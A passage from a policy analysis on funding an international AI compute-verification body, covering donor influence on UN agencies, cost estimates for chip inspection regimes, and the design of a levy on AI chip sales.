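The clearest case is from 2016, when the UN included the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen on its published list of parties that had committed grave violations against children in war. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut money for counter-terrorism and humanitarian programmes unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition, and he did. He then told reporters he had considered the harm that millions of other children might suffer if countries stopped funding UN programmes.

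Saudi Arabia threatened unrelated programmes that the Secretary-General also had to protect, so it did not need to fund the people who compiled the list. The IAEA's salary rule would offer little protection from this kind of pressure, because a donor unhappy with an inspection report could threaten the Agency's work on cancer treatment or nuclear security.

In other cases, donors' influence is inferred. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 per cent of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, and commentators have suggested that this explains why the office shows little interest in governments' human rights abuses. The WHO publishes data on compliance with its rules on disease outbreaks without naming countries, and Daugirdas thinks its dependence on gifts may help explain why. That motive is undocumented, and the WHO's need for governments to let its experts in is reason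 enough to avoid offending them.

The UN human rights office is a counterexample. Voluntary contributions supplied 63 per cent of its $179 million budget in 2019, yet its head, the High Commissioner, criticises governments fairly often. One High Commissioner, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, did not seek a second term because he feared that campaigning for it would mean softening his criticism. Ban was in his last year when he admitted the Saudi pressure, and Gro Harlem Brundtland was in her last months as head of the WHO when she criticised China over the 2003 SARS outbreak. A chief who wants reappointment may keep quiet even if the organisation's funding is secure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would expose its director-general to this problem, since the two governments that pay could also dismiss that person at will.

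*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper on voting rules, finds that large economies can steer resources towards preferred partners where larger contributions bring more votes. It finds no evidence of such favouritism at more democratic institutions such as the UN. That is some reassurance, but the paper studies voting power, so it doesn't settle what effect earmarked gifts have.

### The donors' reply

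Donors can answer that voluntary money is available when members cannot agree on any other funding. The IAEA sets its regular budget for two years at a time, and emergencies can arise between budgets. The United States has a programme for urgent and often unforeseen safeguards needs, worth $5.35 million in 2022, and that year it created a $2 million fund for safeguards in Ukraine. Donors also covered the whole estimated cost of the Iran monitoring in its first year. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2016), a US senator urged Congress to add at least $10.6 million to what the United States gives voluntarily and argued that this would not crowd out other states' contributions.

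Donors might also give less if they could not earmark, since national legislatures find some projects easier to justify than others. Around 2004 the WHO created a category of "core" gifts that its Director-General could spend freely, but in 2016–17 these made up only 4 per cent of its voluntary income.

The weakness in the donors' case is that they can withdraw money as quickly as they give it. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) blames the recent American decision to withhold voluntary funding from much of the UN system for a major financial crisis, with downsizing at the WHO and the International Organization for Migration. Voluntary contributions also help little when the core budget fails. The pause the OPCW announced in November 2026 covered even the work in Syria that donors had partly paid for.

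### Rules for accepting gifts

Justin Curl, a law student at Harvard, makes the most direct proposal for an AI body. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), he argues that the body should be able to perform its core functions even if all voluntary contributions stopped. He reasons that it would often have to make decisions that upset the United States or China, and that neither should be able to shut it down in response. He would allow voluntary money for peripheral work such as one-off reports.

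If donors withdrew their voluntary contributions, the IAEA could continue ordinary inspections but not its monitoring of the Iran deal. Instruments and laboratories are harder to judge, because inspectors could still travel but would have less equipment and wait longer for sample results. An AI body would need to decide in advance whether the software that checks a data centre's workload counts as core. It almost certainly should, because without it inspectors could count chips but could not tell what the chips were doing.

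Curl adopts three rules from Daugirdas for the gifts that remain. A project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could supply more than a set share of a programme's budget, and the organisation would define acceptable restrictions beforehand. A donor could require that its money go to vaccines, for example, but not that the vaccines be made in its own country.

A few token gifts would easily satisfy the minimum number of donors, so the cap matters more, but it could reduce funding. If the IAEA had limited each donor to half of the voluntary cash for safeguards in 2022, it would have had to refuse $7.8 million of the $17.6 million the United States gave, because other donors gave only $9.8 million. A cap gives other members a reason to contribute, but until they do, it reduces the amount of verification.

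Daugirdas explains why such rules should be written down. The WHO has a formal policy that bars private companies from funding its standard-setting work, but it has no such policy for governments. Its legal office screens governments' conditions case by case, and some managers try to avoid relying on a single donor. These practices depend on individual officials, who need good relations with the governments whose money they might refuse. Exceptions can also easily become normal. A published rule would let an official decline a gift without seeming to insult the donor. Daugirdas thinks detailed amendments to financial rules are premature until organisations disclose how they handle gifts now.

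Members could also vote on voluntary money before it arrives. Since 2013 the WHO's assembly has approved the entire budget, including the part that donors fund, with a ceiling on gifts for each category of work. An AI body could do the same to stop a donor from expanding one kind of inspection far beyond what members had agreed, though a government could still threaten an unrelated programme, as Saudi Arabia did. A body with few programmes besides inspection would be less exposed to that threat than the agency Belfield proposes, which would also promote access to AI in poorer countries.

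## How large a chip-verification budget would need to be

An AI verification body that kept a register of chips and inspected a sample of sites would cost roughly $40 million a year. Posting inspectors around the clock at 100 large clusters would bring the cost to about $450 million, and checking what every AI chip in the world was doing could raise it to $1.9 billion. Many of the inputs are guesses, but the gaps between the figures would remain even if some guesses were wrong, because they come mostly from the number of people the body has to keep on site.

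### What existing inspectorates cost

The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification is €171.4 million in 2026, or about $188 million. If donors gave everything the Agency has asked them for, the total would be €222.7 million ($244 million). The OPCW's budget of €83 million ($91 million) covers the whole organisation, not only its inspectors. The body preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty spends roughly $130 million a year. It runs more than 300 monitoring stations that detect signs of nuclear explosions, but it can't carry out inspections until the treaty enters into force.

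Curl estimated the cost of an AI body from the budgets of 20 international organisations, which ranged from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to $3 billion for the International Space Station. He estimated that a body that enforces standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year, and the budgets of all three inspectorates fall within that range. He expected sharing the benefits of AI to cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and joint research to cost the same. Inspection could therefore be a small part of the budget if the body also shared benefits, as Belfield proposes.

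Curl's budget estimate spans a tenfold range, which is not much use to a finance ministry. Curl reached it by analogy with existing organisations, without working out how many sites the body would visit or how many inspectors it would employ.

### Why the cost per inspection misleads

One way to narrow the range would be to multiply the cost of a single inspection by the number an AI body would need. The IAEA's summary of its Safeguards Statement for 2024 reports more than 3,000 field verifications that year, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 for 2025. Dividing €171.4 million by 3,000 gives about €57,000 ($63,000) per verification.

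The €57,000 figure overstates the cost of sending inspectors to a site. Inspections and the evaluation of states take €68.6 million of the verification budget, or about €23,000 per verification. The €57,000 also leaves out whatever donors pay, so it understates the cost of the whole system.

The count of verifications also mixes different jobs. In *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, includes inspections, checks that a facility matches its declared design, and visits to extra locations that some states have agreed to open. Equipment does much of the monitoring between visits. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. When a camera makes a visit unnecessary, the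 IAEA may save money, but its average cost per visit rises.

The biggest problem is that most of the cost is fixed. Aparo writes that the IAEA carried out over 3,000 verifications in 2018 and that its inspectors spent nearly 14,000 days in the field. Nuclear Engineering International gives almost the same figures for 2023. More than 900 people worked on safeguards in 2018, so there were only about 15 field days per person. One more inspection would require some travel and a few days of an inspector's time, but a new AI body would need the training, databases, equipment and analysts that the IAEA already has before it could carry out its first.

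The IAEA's accounts are still useful for estimating unit costs. Dividing the inspections budget by 14,000 field days gives about €4,900 ($5,400) a day, and the average verification takes a little under five days. Dividing the whole verification budget by 900 staff gives about €190,000 ($209,000) per person. These figures are rough because they divide a 2026 budget by 2023 activity and 2018 staffing.

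### Writing the cost as a sum

The body's annual cost can be built up from its tasks:

Annual cost = (sites × visits per site × inspector-days per visit × day rate) + resident staff + monitoring equipment + factory checks + analysis + laboratories + overhead

The estimates below share these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspector | $5,000 per field day | Rounded from the IAEA's inspections line |
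| Length of a visit | 5 inspector-days | Rounded from the IAEA's average |
| Permanent employee | $250,000 a year | Assumed; above the IAEA's average because engineers who understand AI chips are expensive |
| Factories to monitor | 20 | Assumed |
| Overhead | 20 per cent of all other costs | Assumed |

The number of sites is harder to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, which inspectors would not need to visit, but they miss many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and they predate several years of construction.

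Chip counts limit how many large sites there could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted 20.2 million leading AI chips. If each is treated as one H100-equivalent, they could fill at most 2,020 sites of 10,000 chips or 202 sites of 100,000. Nobody has a complete list of where the chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified held only 15 per cent of the total. It was looking only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more.

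### A registry with spot checks

The cheapest arrangement is close to what Belfield proposes, a register of chip transfers backed by random inspections.

If the register covers 800 sites, near the middle of the range for data centres above 10 megawatts, and inspectors visit each one every other year, they would make 400 visits a year. At five inspector-days each, these visits would cost $10 million. Four visits a year to each of 20 factories would add $2 million. The estimate also includes $15 million for 60 staff to run the register and analyse reports, $5 million for equipment and $3 million for a laboratory that examines suspect chips. With overhead, the total is $42 million, slightly below the bottom of Curl's range.

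The visits can be short because inspectors don't need to count every chip. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, or 1 per cent, were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.95. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction missing, not the size of the site. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of 100 chips, or 0.1 per cent, inspectors would have to check about 3,000. As better algorithms made smaller clusters dangerous, inspectors would need to detect smaller losses, so visits would take longer even if the number of sites stayed the same.

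Spot checks can reveal that a registered chip has gone missing, but more visits would not reveal chips that were never registered, which is why the factory checks matter despite their small cost. Spot checks also reveal almost nothing about how the chips are being used, however often they are done.

### Permanent presence at large clusters

The permanent presence that Scher and colleagues want at first is expensive because each post has to be staffed around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week works perhaps 1,750 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so each post needs about five people.

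Staffing two posts around the clock at each of 100 sites would take 1,000 resident inspectors. At $250,000 each, they would cost $250 million a year, more than the IAEA's whole regular budget for nuclear verification. They would work 219,000 eight-hour shifts a year, about 15 times the number of days that IAEA inspectors spend in the field worldwide.

The choice of 100 sites is an assumption. If each held 100,000 H100-equivalents, together they would have about half the chips Epoch AI counted. In this estimate, the other 700 sites stay on the spot-check schedule, at $9 million a year. Two round-the-clock posts at each of the 20 factories, to track new chips from production onwards, cost $50 million. Equipment costs $25 million, which allows $200,000 a year for each of the 100 sites on top of the spot-check kit. Employing 120 analysts costs $30 million, and laboratories cost $10 million. Overhead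 brings the total to about $450 million, near the top of Curl's range.

Two inspectors on shift in a building with 100,000 chips can watch the doors and cameras to see whether chips leave and whether racks that should be switched off stay off. They can't see what the running chips are computing. To learn that, the body would need access to the hardware or to the operator's records.

### Full monitoring of chip use

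To check how the chips were being used, the body would have to account for their computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the verifier reruns a small part of the operator's declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and uses sensors to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work adds up to that total, the site had no computing time left over for a secret training run.

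The trusted clusters would need chips of their own. Rerunning one-thousandth of the work done by 20.2 million chips would take about 20,200 chips. These would cost $631 million at $31,250 per H100, a figure derived from the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, or $158 million a year over an assumed four-year life. Electricity would add about $18 million a year, at one kilowatt per chip and an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, bringing the total to roughly $175 million a year. Checking 1 per cent of the work would cost ten times as much.

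The treaty would partly determine the number of sites. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips. If they consolidated everything into 200 sites of about 100,000 chips each, with two posts at each site to watch the building and two to check workloads, the body would need 4,000 residents, at a cost of $1 billion a year. Without consolidation, the policy would be unaffordable, because two round-the-clock posts at 10,000 sites, the low estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, would take 100,000 people and $25 billion a year before overhead.

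The table shows all three cases in millions of dollars a year.

| Component | Registry with spot checks | Permanent presence | Full monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to sites | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Resident staff | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Monitoring equipment | 5 | 25 | 200 |
| Factory checks | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Registry and analysis | 15 | 30 | 275 |
| Laboratories | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Overhead | 7 | 75 | 317 |
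| Total | 42 | 449 | 1,902 |

Under full monitoring, the budget for visits covers 100 challenge inspections a year, each taking 20 inspector-days. The analysis budget covers 400 staff and the trusted clusters. The equipment budget is based on an assumed $1 million per site, which may well be wrong because some of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

Full monitoring would cost almost four times Curl's upper limit. He based his figure on organisations that inspect at intervals and don't try to track in detail what the equipment does all day.

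### Which assumptions move the total most

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the permanent-presence estimate, which starts at about $450 million.

| Change | New annual total |
|---|---|
| Two residents per site on ordinary working hours, not round-the-clock posts | $210 million |
| One round-the-clock post per site, not two | $300 million |
| Visiting inspectors cost $10,000 a day, not $5,000 | $460 million |
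| Each employee costs $300,000, not $250,000 | $530 million |
| 335 permanently staffed sites, not 100 | $1.2 billion |
| 1,325 permanently staffed sites, not 100 | $4.4 billion |

Each additional site adds about $3.2 million a year with overhead, so where the treaty sets the threshold for a "large" cluster could change the budget by billions of dollars. The shift pattern affects the budget nearly as much. Having two resident inspectors at each site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at each plant, cuts the total by more than half. A negotiator who wanted to save money without weakening the treaty's text could agree to "resident inspectors" and leave their hours unspecified. Travel costs, which governments often complain about, have little effect on the total.

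Visit frequency does affect the cost of the cheap arrangement, the registry with spot checks. Inspecting all 800 sites four times a year would triple its cost to about $126 million.

The largest saving in full monitoring would come from replacing resident inspectors with remote checks. If the body could rely on these and visit each of the 200 sites only once a quarter, site staffing would fall from $1 billion to $20 million and the total budget to about $730 million. The remote equipment might cost more than $1 million per site, which would reduce the saving.

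A cheaper technical option is to make chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have an outside connection too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. The group could still run an existing model and send out the text it produced. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the limits were in place but would not need to see the operator's code.

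### Costs outside the body's budget

Operators would pay for some of the verification themselves, and their costs could far exceed the inspectors' salaries. Suppose a monitoring device cost $100 per chip. Fitting one to all 20.2 million chips would cost $2 billion, slightly more than a year of full monitoring. Baker and colleagues warn that some insecure chips may have to be replaced. Replacing every chip at $31,250 each would cost about $630 billion, but operators would never face that extreme cost all at once, since they replace old chips anyway. A treaty could let existing chips reach the end of their normal lives and require secure ones from then on, though it would need more inspectors in the meantime.

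Operators would also lose money on any chips the body made them switch off because it could not verify their use. A site with 100,000 H100s holds about $3.1 billion of hardware, which loses about $780 million of value a year over a four-year life, whether or not it runs. Leaving one site idle for a year would therefore cost its owner three times what the body would spend on resident inspectors at 100 sites. Operators would have a strong reason to support generous funding for inspectors if it kept their chips running.

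Designing verification into new data centres would reduce these costs. The nuclear industry calls this practice "safeguards by design", and a World Nuclear News *Viewpoint* says it lowers the operational burden and the risk of costly retrofitting. The same should be true of AI, perhaps more so, because companies are building many large data centres now, and those that open before a treaty is signed would need to be adapted.

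The budget would also need to cover research early on. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research before anyone can use them, though inspectors could count chips and install cameras straight away. One design for a secure processor that monitors an AI chip might take less than two years to develop and test, and could then be fitted to existing chips. Baker and colleagues list open problems, such as detecting code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial rerun. They also call for pilot programmes and for attempts to break the proposed systems before any treaty relies on them.

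If 200 engineers worked on these problems at $500,000 each, including test equipment, the programme would cost $100 million a year, or $200 million to $500 million over the two to five years that Scher and colleagues expect chip security features to take. Because the work could save more than $1 billion a year on resident staff, it would be a good investment even with only a 50% chance of success.

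If this research were done before the body existed, someone else would have to pay for it. Baker and colleagues suggest AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Curl puts the British AI safety institute's budget at £100 million ($132 million) and the American one's at $10 million, so a single government could fund a programme of this size.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three of them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, need little preparation. A few dozen interviewers would cost about as much as the resident inspectors at four or five sites. It is unclear how well interviews would work, because that depends on whether people involved in a violation can lie undetected. But each method adds some evidence, so a body short of money could use interviews to compensate for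 more limited inspections.

### What money cannot buy

A bigger budget would not always produce better verification. Curl thinks politics is probably a larger barrier than funding for an AI body that enforces standards. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply chain for AI hardware, and he asks why they would give authority to an international organisation when they can write export controls themselves.

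His point explains why no such body exists, but is less convincing about how one would fare once it did. The IAEA and the OPCW both have mandates that their members accept, yet both ran short of cash in 2026. Export controls are also a poor substitute for inspection, because they can limit how many chips reach China but cannot show the American government what China does with the chips it has, or reassure China about American data centres.

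Inspectors' legal authority also limits what they can find out. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For another 31 states, which had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. An AI treaty without challenge inspections would similarly let inspectors confirm that declared clusters were in order, but not that there were no undeclared ones, however many staff they had.

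Even a well-funded search might miss small hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be identified by its cooling towers, whereas a site of 1,000 needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and hotels use. A site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw at least as much power. The verification body could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 either if a government worked to conceal them. The search would be most intensive when the treaty began. After that, if the body tracked every new chip from the factory, no new chips could reach hidden sites.

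A budget also cannot get inspectors into a country that refuses them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) reported that its verification stopped when the attacks began and that it had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of that month. Iran later let inspectors visit each undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable".

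By June 2026 Iran was refusing field verification everywhere except the Bushehr power plant. A joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify. That material included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA already had inspectors and equipment, so doubling its verification budget would not have got them into the damaged sites.

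A gap like this could do more harm to an AI body. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors locate chips once and then watch them continuously, so nobody has to search for them again. If a government expelled the inspectors for six months, its operators could move chips out of large, visible data centres and into containers. When the inspectors returned, they would have to recount the chips at declared sites, then look for the missing ones in places where satellites and electricity records would be little help.

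## How a chip levy would be charged, collected and kept steady

A levy of about 0.1 per cent on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise roughly $450 million a year, enough to post inspectors permanently at 100 large clusters. Chip buyers would hardly notice a charge that small. It would be harder to define what to charge for, choose a collector, and get the money to the verification body without a government delaying it. The body would also need other income in years when the treaty cut chip production.

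### What to charge for

Negotiators could base the levy on wafers, finished chips, computing capacity or sale price.

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a plant prints many processors. Advanced wafers are easy to count because few plants make them, but the production lines that make AI chips also make chips for other products. The lawyer Vivian Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, names Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek among the companies that reportedly depend on the same TSMC processes as some of Nvidia's AI chips. A wafer levy would therefore fall on phone processors too, unless the collector knew what was on each wafer. It would also charge for faulty processors that the plant throws away.

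A flat fee per finished chip would fit well with a register that lists every chip by serial number, because the collector would only have to count new entries. But chips differ greatly in power, so a flat fee would favour buyers of the most powerful ones, and chipmakers could try to design products that fell just outside the definition of an AI chip. Nvidia did something similar when it designed the weaker H20 for Chinese buyers after the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips (Macao News, *The US announces a controversial new levy on exporters of chips*, 2025). A levy of a few dollars would give a company much less reason to redesign a chip than the export ban did.

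A fee on computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, would avoid favouring large chips, because an owner would pay the same for one powerful chip as for several weaker ones with the same total capacity. Each new chip would need an agreed conversion rate, which is not simple to set when one chip is better at training AI models and another at running them. The price of a given amount of computing also tends to fall, so a fixed fee per H100-equivalent would become a larger share of the price over time.

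A levy set as a percentage of the sale price needs no technical conversion, but some AI chips are never sold. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, design chips for their own data centres. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's costs were 25 per cent of its revenue. If Alphabet paid the levy on its manufacturing costs instead, and had costs similar to Nvidia's, it would pay about a quarter as much as the buyer of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Sellers could also reduce the levy by moving part of the price from the chip to software or a support contract.

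A levy on computing capacity would suit a verification body best, because inspectors would use the same unit to decide which clusters to watch. Sale price is more useful for estimating how high the levy would need to be, because Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter.

### The rate

The levy rate a body needs is its budget divided by the levy base. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, or about $356 billion a year. On that base, a budget of $200 million would need a rate of 0.06 per cent. In November Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the following quarter, or about $430 billion a year, which would lower the rate to 0.05 per cent.

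The last column of the table shows what the levy would add to the price of a $31,250 H100 at the rate based on the October quarter.

| Annual budget | Rate on $356 billion | Rate on $430 billion | Levy per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.06% | 0.05% | $15 |
| $500 million | 0.14% | 0.12% | $36 |
| $1 billion | 0.28% | 0.23% | $73 |
| $1.9 billion | 0.53% | 0.44% | $138 |

The most expensive arrangement, monitoring what every AI chip was doing, would add less than half a per cent to the price, so demand would change little even if Nvidia passed the cost on.

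Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter was 110 per cent higher than a year earlier, so multiplying one quarter's sales by four gives only a crude estimate of a year's. A fixed rate of 0.1 per cent would have raised about $51 million in the October 2025 quarter and $108 million a year later, although the inspectors' work would not have doubled. Whoever set the rate would have to reset it every year or let the body collect far more than it needed.

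The levy's base should be predictable in ordinary years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and expects to use $203 billion of that in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Those commitments are a rough guide to how much Nvidia plans to make, though a treaty cap could quickly make them useless for forecasting.

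Nvidia's data-centre revenue is also an imperfect base for the levy because it includes networking equipment and ordinary central processors. Nvidia now sells these processors separately, and Tom's Hardware reports strong demand for them. A levy on AI chips alone would have to exclude both kinds of product. Otherwise it would be a levy on data-centre hardware in general. If as much as half the revenue came from products other than AI chips, a $500 million budget would need a rate of 0.23 per cent instead of 0.12.

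The figure also leaves out AMD's AI chips, the ones Alphabet and Amazon make for themselves, and all those made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales outside data centres, worth $8.2 billion in the October quarter, include workstations with the same generation of processor as its data-centre products. A 0.12 per cent levy on those sales would raise only about $38 million a year, and the collector would have to deal with many small buyers.

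Adding the other makers' chips would lower the rate for everyone, but it would matter more for fairness, since the United States would be unlikely to accept a levy that Nvidia paid and Huawei did not. Huawei doesn't sell at Nvidia's prices, which is another reason to charge for computing capacity.

### Who collects, and when

The foundry is the earliest point where the levy could be collected. TSMC makes most of the processors, and inspectors would already be watching its plants, so it could pay most of the levy as each processor left. But TSMC knows its own price, not Nvidia's, and other companies add the memory later, so it could pay a fee on computing capacity but would struggle to pay a percentage of the final price. TSMC is also based in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims as its territory, so a treaty that included China would need a special arrangement to bind the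 company.

The chip seller could pay the levy every quarter on the chips it had shipped, since it knows the price and the buyer, and auditors already check its accounts. The treaty should make the levy due at shipment instead of when the customer pays, because Nvidia gives some large customers extended payment terms. For a company that makes chips for its own use, installation in a data centre could count as the sale.

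Customs officers already collect charges on goods and can hold a shipment until someone pays. However, they would miss chips made and used in the same country, and they might charge others twice, because a processor can cross several borders before it reaches a data centre. Governments also tend to grant exemptions from tariffs. The United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips in January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) lists its exemptions for chips used in American data centres, research, start-ups, industry and the public sector. A levy to fund inspectors would leave out many of the largest clusters if it had the same exemptions.

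A customs charge can also leave chips untaxed for months. In November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A levy due at shipment would already have been collected on these chips, but one due on entry to the mainland would not.

The seller looks like the most practical collector, and the foundry's records could be used to check its payments. If TSMC reported delivering a million processors to Nvidia and Nvidia paid the levy on 900,000, the verification body could ask about the other 100,000. Some would be faulty or still in a warehouse, but the rest might have gone missing. Collecting the levy would therefore also give inspectors evidence.

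### How the money reaches the body

Nvidia could pay the levy to the US Treasury, which would pass it to the verification body. Governments are familiar with this arrangement, and it would probably cause the fewest legal problems. It would also give the US government more power over the body's income than it has over the IAEA's. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's assessed contributions, but if the levy came mostly from American chip companies and passed through the Treasury, the US government could hold back most of the body's budget. Congress could pass a law that transferred the money automatically, without a vote each year, but it could also repeal that law.

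Collecting the levy in the buyer's country would spread the money among more treasuries. In the July quarter, customers with headquarters outside the United States accounted for 38 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so the US Treasury would collect about 62 per cent of a levy on its sales. These shares are unreliable because Nvidia classifies sales by where its direct customer has its headquarters, and many direct customers build servers for someone else. Treaty members would need to trace each chip to the data centre where it ended up, which the register should make possible.

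Alternatively, chipmakers could pay the body directly. The body would register a chip only after receiving the levy, and data centres could not legally install unregistered chips, so a chipmaker would have to pay before data centres could legally use its chips. Governments would still have to ban the installation of unregistered chips, and a government could order its companies to stop paying.

Direct payment by companies would still make it harder for governments to withhold money. A government can delay its assessed contribution simply by not paying and citing a late budget. To stop companies from paying a levy directly, it would have to order them not to, and the other members and the press would notice. The treaty could also require the state where a company has its headquarters to pay if the company doesn't.

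### When the treaty shrinks the base

A production levy is charged once, when a chip is made or first sold. Its main weakness is that its income depends on how many chips companies make, which a treaty might deliberately reduce. If a treaty halted production completely, the levy would raise nothing.

Suppose the world has 20.2 million AI chips, the number Epoch AI counted, and each lasts four years, so companies replace about 5 million a year. Companies currently buy many more chips than they retire, but assuming a steady stock keeps the arithmetic simple. To raise $450 million a year, a production levy would have to be $89 per new chip. A stock fee, charged yearly on each installed chip, would have to be $22.

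Suppose a cap halves output to about 2.5 million chips a year. The production levy would then raise $225 million, half of what the body needs. The inspectors' work would hardly change, because the large clusters would still be open and the factories would still need monitoring. Diversion might even become more tempting, since scarce chips would fetch higher prices on the black market.

The table compares the money available, in millions of dollars, under four arrangements, both with this cap and with a complete halt. It assumes that the body needs $450 million and leaves its rates unchanged.

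| Arrangement | Output halves, year 1 | Output halves, year 4 | Output stops, year 1 | Output stops, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production levy alone | 225 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock fee alone | 394 | 225 | 338 | 0 |
| Production levy and a $450 million reserve | 450 | 225 | 450 | 0 |
| Production levy and an assessed backstop | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

If chip production halved, a levy could still raise the same revenue if the body were free to double its rate to $178, a small addition to the price of a $31,250 chip. Even after a 90 per cent cut in production, the levy could still work at about $890 per chip, or nearly 3 per cent of the price. If production almost stopped, however, a levy on a few thousand permitted chips could not fund a worldwide inspectorate at any plausible rate.

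A levy on the sale price would lose less revenue than a flat fee if scarcity pushed prices up. If output halved and prices rose by half, sales revenue would fall by a quarter and the levy would raise $338 million. Nobody knows how much prices would rise, so the body shouldn't count on higher prices in its budget.

**The stock fee** falls more slowly because owners keep paying it on old chips until they retire them. It also follows the inspectors' workload more closely, though not exactly, since a half-empty data centre needs about as many guards as a full one. The income would probably last longer than the table shows, because owners who couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones running, and most of the world's AI chips are fairly new after several years of rapid growth.

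The fee would give owners a small reason to keep the register accurate. An owner who had to pay $22 a year for a broken chip would be more likely to have the body certify its destruction, as Scher and colleagues would require. It would also give owners a reason to hide working chips, but the fee is tiny compared with the roughly $7,800 of value that an H100 loses each year, so anyone hiding chips would be doing it for other reasons.

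Finding everyone who should pay is harder. If only the owners of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI could trace paid $22 a chip, the fee would raise about $350 million instead of $450 million. A production levy could start as soon as the treaty did, because a few sellers would pay it, but a stock fee would have to wait for a reasonably complete register.

A reserve of $450 million would cover the body's lost revenue through two years of halved chip output or one year of a complete halt. To build that reserve over four years, the body would need to charge a quarter more than its running costs, which would raise the rate on Nvidia's sales from about 0.10 to 0.13 per cent. A reserve of one month's spending, the size the IAEA's secretariat wants, would cover the shortfall from halved output for only two months.

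A much larger reserve could replace the levy altogether. If investments earned 3 per cent a year after inflation, a fund of $15 billion would pay $450 million a year indefinitely. A 1 per cent levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise the $15 billion in about three and a half years at the current pace. The fund would be most useful if a halt followed, because it would not depend on chip sales or annual contributions. But governments would have to start the levy years before the halt, and they would be tempted to spend the money on something else. Members would also have to agree where to invest it, which would be awkward if they chose bonds issued by a government under inspection.

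**An assessed backstop** would oblige each member state to pay a set share of any shortfall. If output halved for a year, leaving $225 million missing, the United States would owe about $56 million under the IAEA's percentages, and a state with a UN rate of 0.1 per cent would owe about $216,000. If only the United States and China contributed, in equal shares, each would owe $112.5 million. The backstop is the only arrangement in the table that still provides the full amount in the fourth year of a halt. By then it would simply be a system of state contributions, with the same problem of late payment.

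These methods work better together than separately. A stock fee could pay the running costs once the register was complete, and a reserve could cover a sudden drop in levy income while the secretariat billed member states. States would probably still have to pay for the last part of the work. If production stopped for good and the old chips wore out, there would be no chips left to charge for, but inspectors would still have to check that the closed factories stayed closed. Under the earlier assumptions, continuous monitoring of 20 factories would cost about $60 million a year, including overhead.

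### What happened to the American charge on chips for China

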